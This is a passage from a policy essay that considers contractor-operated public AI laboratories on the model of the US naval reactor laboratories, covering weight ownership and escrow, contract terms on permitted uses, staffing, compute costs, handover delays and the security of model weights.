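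Researchers at Forethought, a research institute, judged in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that it would probably be harmful for governments to combine the leading AI laboratories, mainly because doing so could concentrate too much power in a few hands. A combined project would also leave the government without an outside company that already knew the work.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws lessons for governing AI internationally from Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites at first, but Intelsat's own staff had taken over by the end of the 1970s. Intelsat could replace Comsat without interrupting service because its members jointly owned the satellites. It also had several years to prepare, and satellite technology changed more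 slowly than AI does now.

### What the contracts would need to say

The simplest rule for weights, code and data would be the one used at the naval laboratories, where the government owns whatever the operator makes under the contract. A leading AI company would probably resist, since it would arrive with models and methods it had developed with private money. As a compromise, the company could keep ownership of its earlier work and give the government a permanent licence to use and modify it.

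Another compromise is escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the company goes bankrupt, loses the contract or refuses to continue. The copy would be useful only if it came with the code, instructions for running the model and records of how the company trained it, and if the company updated it with each new model. Officials could test the arrangement by running the copy on government computers once or twice a year, without the company's help.

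Even complete ownership might not give the next operator a model that behaves as the government wants. The appeals court accepted that Claude's training alone could limit what the Pentagon did with it, even if Anthropic no longer had access to the model. A new operator would inherit those limits along with the weights, and would need the skill, data and computers to retrain the model to change them.

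The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses. The naval contracts settle that question at the start, because the operator accepts the government's directions on the work. An AI company with strict limits on military use might not bid on those terms. The government would then have to write the limits into the contract or choose from fewer companies. Limits in the contract would also bind the next operator, while a company's own usage policy would stop applying once the company was replaced.

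A new operator could let all staff keep their pay and credit for years of service, as Bechtel did at Knolls in 2009. It could not easily replace shares in the old company. Staff who kept those shares would profit if the old company did better than the public laboratory, and in the 1998 competition for Bettis, Naval Reactors worried about much weaker incentives than that. The contract could require employees to sell such shares, or put them under independent management, before they worked on the project. Either rule might drive some staff away.

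The contract would also have to settle whether the laboratory could keep using the outgoing company's models for research. Without that right, a new operator would have to rebuild much of the laboratory's daily work around other models. The old company might object that a rival was using its best models to catch up, so the government and the company would do better to agree on this before the work begins than during a changeover.

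**Computers.** Government-owned data centres would stay in place when the company running an AI laboratory left, as the buildings and prototypes did at the naval laboratories. They would also be very expensive. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That is more than the Department of Energy and the Navy together have spent on the naval laboratories in any full year of Fluor's contracts.

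Leasing computing capacity would be cheaper at first, but the government would need a clause in each lease that let it transfer the capacity to another operator, similar to the rule that a new operator of a naval laboratory takes over the existing subcontracts. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements, so a successor that took them over would owe years of payments.

When Naval Reactors combined the Bettis and Knolls contracts in 2008, it gave up having a second operator ready to take over. The case for keeping two operators is stronger in AI, because models go out of date quickly and an outside company would have less time to learn. But each operator would need so much computing power that few governments could pay for both. The two might also race each other and take less care over safety. It would be cheaper to have one company train the models and another test them, but the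 testing company might not be able to take over the training.

### Objections

Replacing the company would slow the laboratory's progress. The 2018 naval competition and handover took nine months. If AI research is changing as fast as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest, a laboratory that lost nine months could fall far behind.

The naval record gives a partial answer. Bechtel ran the laboratories until the day Fluor took over, so a competition does not have to stop the research, although an operator that expects to lose has little reason to start anything ambitious. Everyday approvals would cause a more persistent delay. AI researchers who are used to starting an experiment the same day would find the naval rules on publications and consultants slow, and a public project would have to decide which of those rules it needed.

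The best people would leave, because public pay could not match the shares that private companies offer, and some would refuse military work on principle. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that AI researchers can threaten to leave together. The naval engineers are a poor guide here because they knew when they joined that the Navy was the customer.

Some researchers, though, might accept lower pay for access to very large computers, or because they want the public to control the technology. A public project might therefore keep more of the staff it recruited itself than of the staff it took over from a company. As models do more of the research, losing any one engineer may matter less. But the people who remain would have more to supervise, so losing the most experienced of them could matter more.

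I think the hardest objection to answer is that officials could not judge the work. A government could write ownership and contract terms in a few months, but it could not develop expertise that quickly.

Naval Reactors had about 50 years of practice before it replaced an operator at Bettis. A government that started an AI project now would have to compete with AI companies for expert staff. If the government relied on the operator to explain its own results, it would repeat a weakness that GAO found at the spent fuel building in Idaho, where Fluor explained its own overruns.

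A government could start smaller by placing its own technical staff inside a company that already sells to it, with a right to see tests and internal reports. This would train officials who could later write a contract, compare bids and judge research plans, but it would not let the government replace the company.

**A handover would make the model's weights easier to steal.** *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways an attacker might steal them. A changeover would make several of these easier, because accounts, passwords and access rights would change hands while some staff were resentful or about to leave. Holding the weights in escrow would add another copy to protect.

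When a new company took over Bettis or Knolls, the secret material could stay in the same guarded buildings, and the same people went on handling it. An AI laboratory that rented its computers from four or five suppliers would have no single guarded site for its model weights. The government could ask the outgoing company to delete its copies, but it could not be sure the company had done so unless the government had controlled every machine that held the weights from the start.
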